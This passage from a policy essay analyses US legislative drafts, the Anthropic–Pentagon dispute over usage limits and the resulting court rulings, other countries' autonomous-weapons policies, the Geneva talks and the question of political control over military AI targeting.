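The records would help investigators after a mistaken strike, and over time the near misses would show how often people catch the software's errors. But Congress would give much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational test office, and the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

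**The Coons-Reed draft.** The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. Its reviews are stricter than the directive's in some ways. They would start earlier and expire, and they would cover weapons the directive exempts, unless the draft's own exceptions apply.

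In another way they are weaker. The draft gives both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of requiring three signatures at each stage. That official must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, but the under secretary for policy has no part in either review. Arms Control Today describes the committee's version as codifying the existing review, so that version may have restored the three-signature requirement.

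The draft also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels depend on how dangerous a failure would be, and neither specifies what a person has to do. Its reviews cover AI capabilities as well as weapons, which would partly answer Bondar and Mande's objection that targeting software escapes scrutiny. But one of its exceptions is for autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a lawyer could argue that this exempts Maven.

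Another exception covers a weapon that no operator continuously monitors, provided that the defence secretary has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives. The secretary must then notify the four congressional defence committees, any one of which could block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

This is a sensible test, because the secretary would need evidence about a particular weapon doing a particular job. It is also a stronger check than the present rule on waivers, which only requires the Pentagon to notify the committees afterwards. But it may not be enforceable. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, and a committee has a weaker claim than a whole house, so a president might treat a committee's objection as advice.

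Senator Kelly's amendment to the defense bill would turn the 2023 directive into law. Its real value is that the Pentagon could no longer weaken the standard by itself. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that it would effectively override Trump's June order by preventing the removal of people from the kill chain. That overstates its effect, because the directive already allows weapons that choose their own targets. A commander who launches a radar-hunting drone and answers for the result arguably exercises ultimate responsibility, even if nobody approved the radar it hit. Kelly still voted against the whole bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of openness.

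The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate had not passed a version by mid-November, though negotiators from both chambers were already working on a joint text (The New Arab, *What is Section 219, the new US-Israel defence cooperation bill?*). On 5 December, lawmakers were still arguing over the Iran war and cooperation with Israel (Yeni Şafak, *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*). Those disputes could delay the rules on autonomy, which have attracted much less attention.

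Delay might not hurt those rules' chances, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed, the draft's co-author, as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. But the new Congress would have to start again with a new bill, which Trump could veto.

### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's model Claude was already in Maven when the company and the Pentagon began to dispute who sets the limits on its use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms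 for military users had always included both, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

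**The Pentagon's case.** Trump wrote that the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints decide how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Thayer (2026) explains the practical worry better in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that commanders cannot be sure what they will be able to do when a supplier of essential software reserves control over lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Companies might also set different limits, so what a weapon could do would depend on whose software it ran.

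Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that Anthropic knew this from training and testing it. According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, the company's head of policy testified that it had offered contract language disclaiming any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

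The word "veto" poorly describes a limit that both sides knew about before the contract began, since the Pentagon could have bought elsewhere. The word fits better as forces grow dependent on a product, because removing it can take a long time by wartime standards. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

Anthropic also mixed an argument about reliability with one about morality. Its evidence on whether Claude can reliably choose targets deserves weight, because few people outside the company have tested the model as much. But it also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide a country's position on the morality of autonomous weapons in general, though a company may still decline to take part. The reliability argument should weaken as models improve, but the moral one might not.

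The limits were weaker in practice than either side implied, because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

**OpenAI's agreement.** OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks with the department collapsed. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract permits all lawful purposes but forbids using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The government therefore largely decides when human control is required, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target. OpenAI also limited its models to cloud servers, so they cannot run on drones, but a model on a server could still choose targets and send orders by radio.

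On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the claims in its California lawsuit. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had no sound basis for calling it a saboteur. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a danger. She wrote that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

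A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the two cases depend on different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation even without bad intent.

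Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a repost of an ABC News report. Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose, since every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, though the majority's is closer to the literal meaning of "manipulate".

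The California ruling and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other statute both still stand. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court did not appear to have answered by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

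Both cases concern what the government can do to a supplier that refuses to help, not who may let a machine strike. This matters because suppliers know their products' faults. Seventeen former security officials warned the appeals court that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). But even an unpunished refusal restricts only one company's software, so a rule for every weapon has to come from government.

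### Policy and practice in other countries

| Country | Stated policy | Known practice |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Human involvement that suits the context | Automatic Phalanx guns on warships; a reported move in 2026 towards letting AI select targets |
| China | A ban on a narrow class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons | Work on drone swarms; little public information about who approves strikes |
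| Russia | No binding new rules; each state decides how to keep control | Drones such as the V2U, whose degree of autonomy analysts dispute |
| Israel | Existing law is sufficient | The Harpy; Lavender, whose use officers and the military describe differently |
| Ukraine | A person decides on each strike | Drones able to select targets themselves; no public count of strikes without approval |

All five governments can claim to keep people involved, because their wording is broad or their practice is hard to check. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI accepts that human involvement may consist of setting a weapon's limits before launch. The reported move towards AI target selection might therefore need no change in that policy, even if it changed a great deal for people in the target area. Much depends on whether "select" means only proposing targets for an officer to approve, as Maven does,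 or also attacking them.

China's position is narrower than its support for a ban suggests. In a 2022 paper for the talks in Geneva, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, the definition excludes any weapon that can be stopped, and hardly any army wants one that it cannot stop.

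Ukraine's policy is the most demanding of the five and, with too few soldiers and heavy jamming, probably the hardest to keep.

### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

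The talks work by consensus, so either country could block a treaty there. Supporters could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five European countries near Russia, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave. A binding treaty thus matters most to governments that already want to comply, and even they can leave when they feel threatened.

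A nonbinding text could include the countries with the largest armies and might take less time to negotiate. It would also be easier to ignore, and governments could sign it just to appear to be doing something. Whether the text is binding matters less than whether it is specific. If a treaty required "meaningful human control" without defining it, each government could declare its existing weapons compliant. Outsiders would at least have something definite to check if governments promised never to let software choose people as targets, even if that promise were nonbinding.

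### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" but did not mention military decisions specifically.

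If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding is much wider but also much vaguer than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which the White House at least put in writing. Even switching on a Harpy could count as involvement, so the two governments could believe they had agreed to quite different things.

Even a written agreement would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles in a silo, but two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting that requires an operator's approval, and a crew could change that setting after the inspectors left. The two governments might more easily agree to keep autonomous weapons away from each other's crewed ships and aircraft, because each could see where the other's drones were. They could also report accidents through the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced in September. Neither step would require them to agree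 on a definition of human control.

### How much distant leaders need to know

Soldiers have long complained about politicians who choose targets from far away. During the Vietnam War, Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers picked bombing targets over Tuesday lunches at the White House. Air commanders objected that the restrictions deprived them of surprise and exposed pilots to danger. Johnson was worried about bringing China into the war, a risk that pilots were not in a position to judge.

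The soldiers are mostly right about individual strikes. A president in Washington cannot tell whether a truck is a launcher, let alone review 1,000 targets in a day. Most legislators are not equipped to judge whether a confidence score of 0.9 is reliable in snow.

The objection is much weaker when leaders set limits on a whole class of weapon. Engineers have no special authority to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, or whether such weapons may attack people, operate near a border or fly over a city. Politicians can answer those questions without understanding a neural network, as long as testers report error rates honestly and officers explain how a restriction would weaken their forces in battle.

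Leaders don't always use their power for restraint. The White House, for example, demanded an overwhelming first assault on Iran. This is a reason to involve a legislature as well, since its members can demand error rates and records of past strikes that the government would rather not publish.

A political decision can also go out of date. The Coons-Reed draft would keep each approval valid for three years. A weapon whose software was updated monthly could go through 36 versions in that time. The draft requires tests after changes, but the officials who gave the approval might never see the results.
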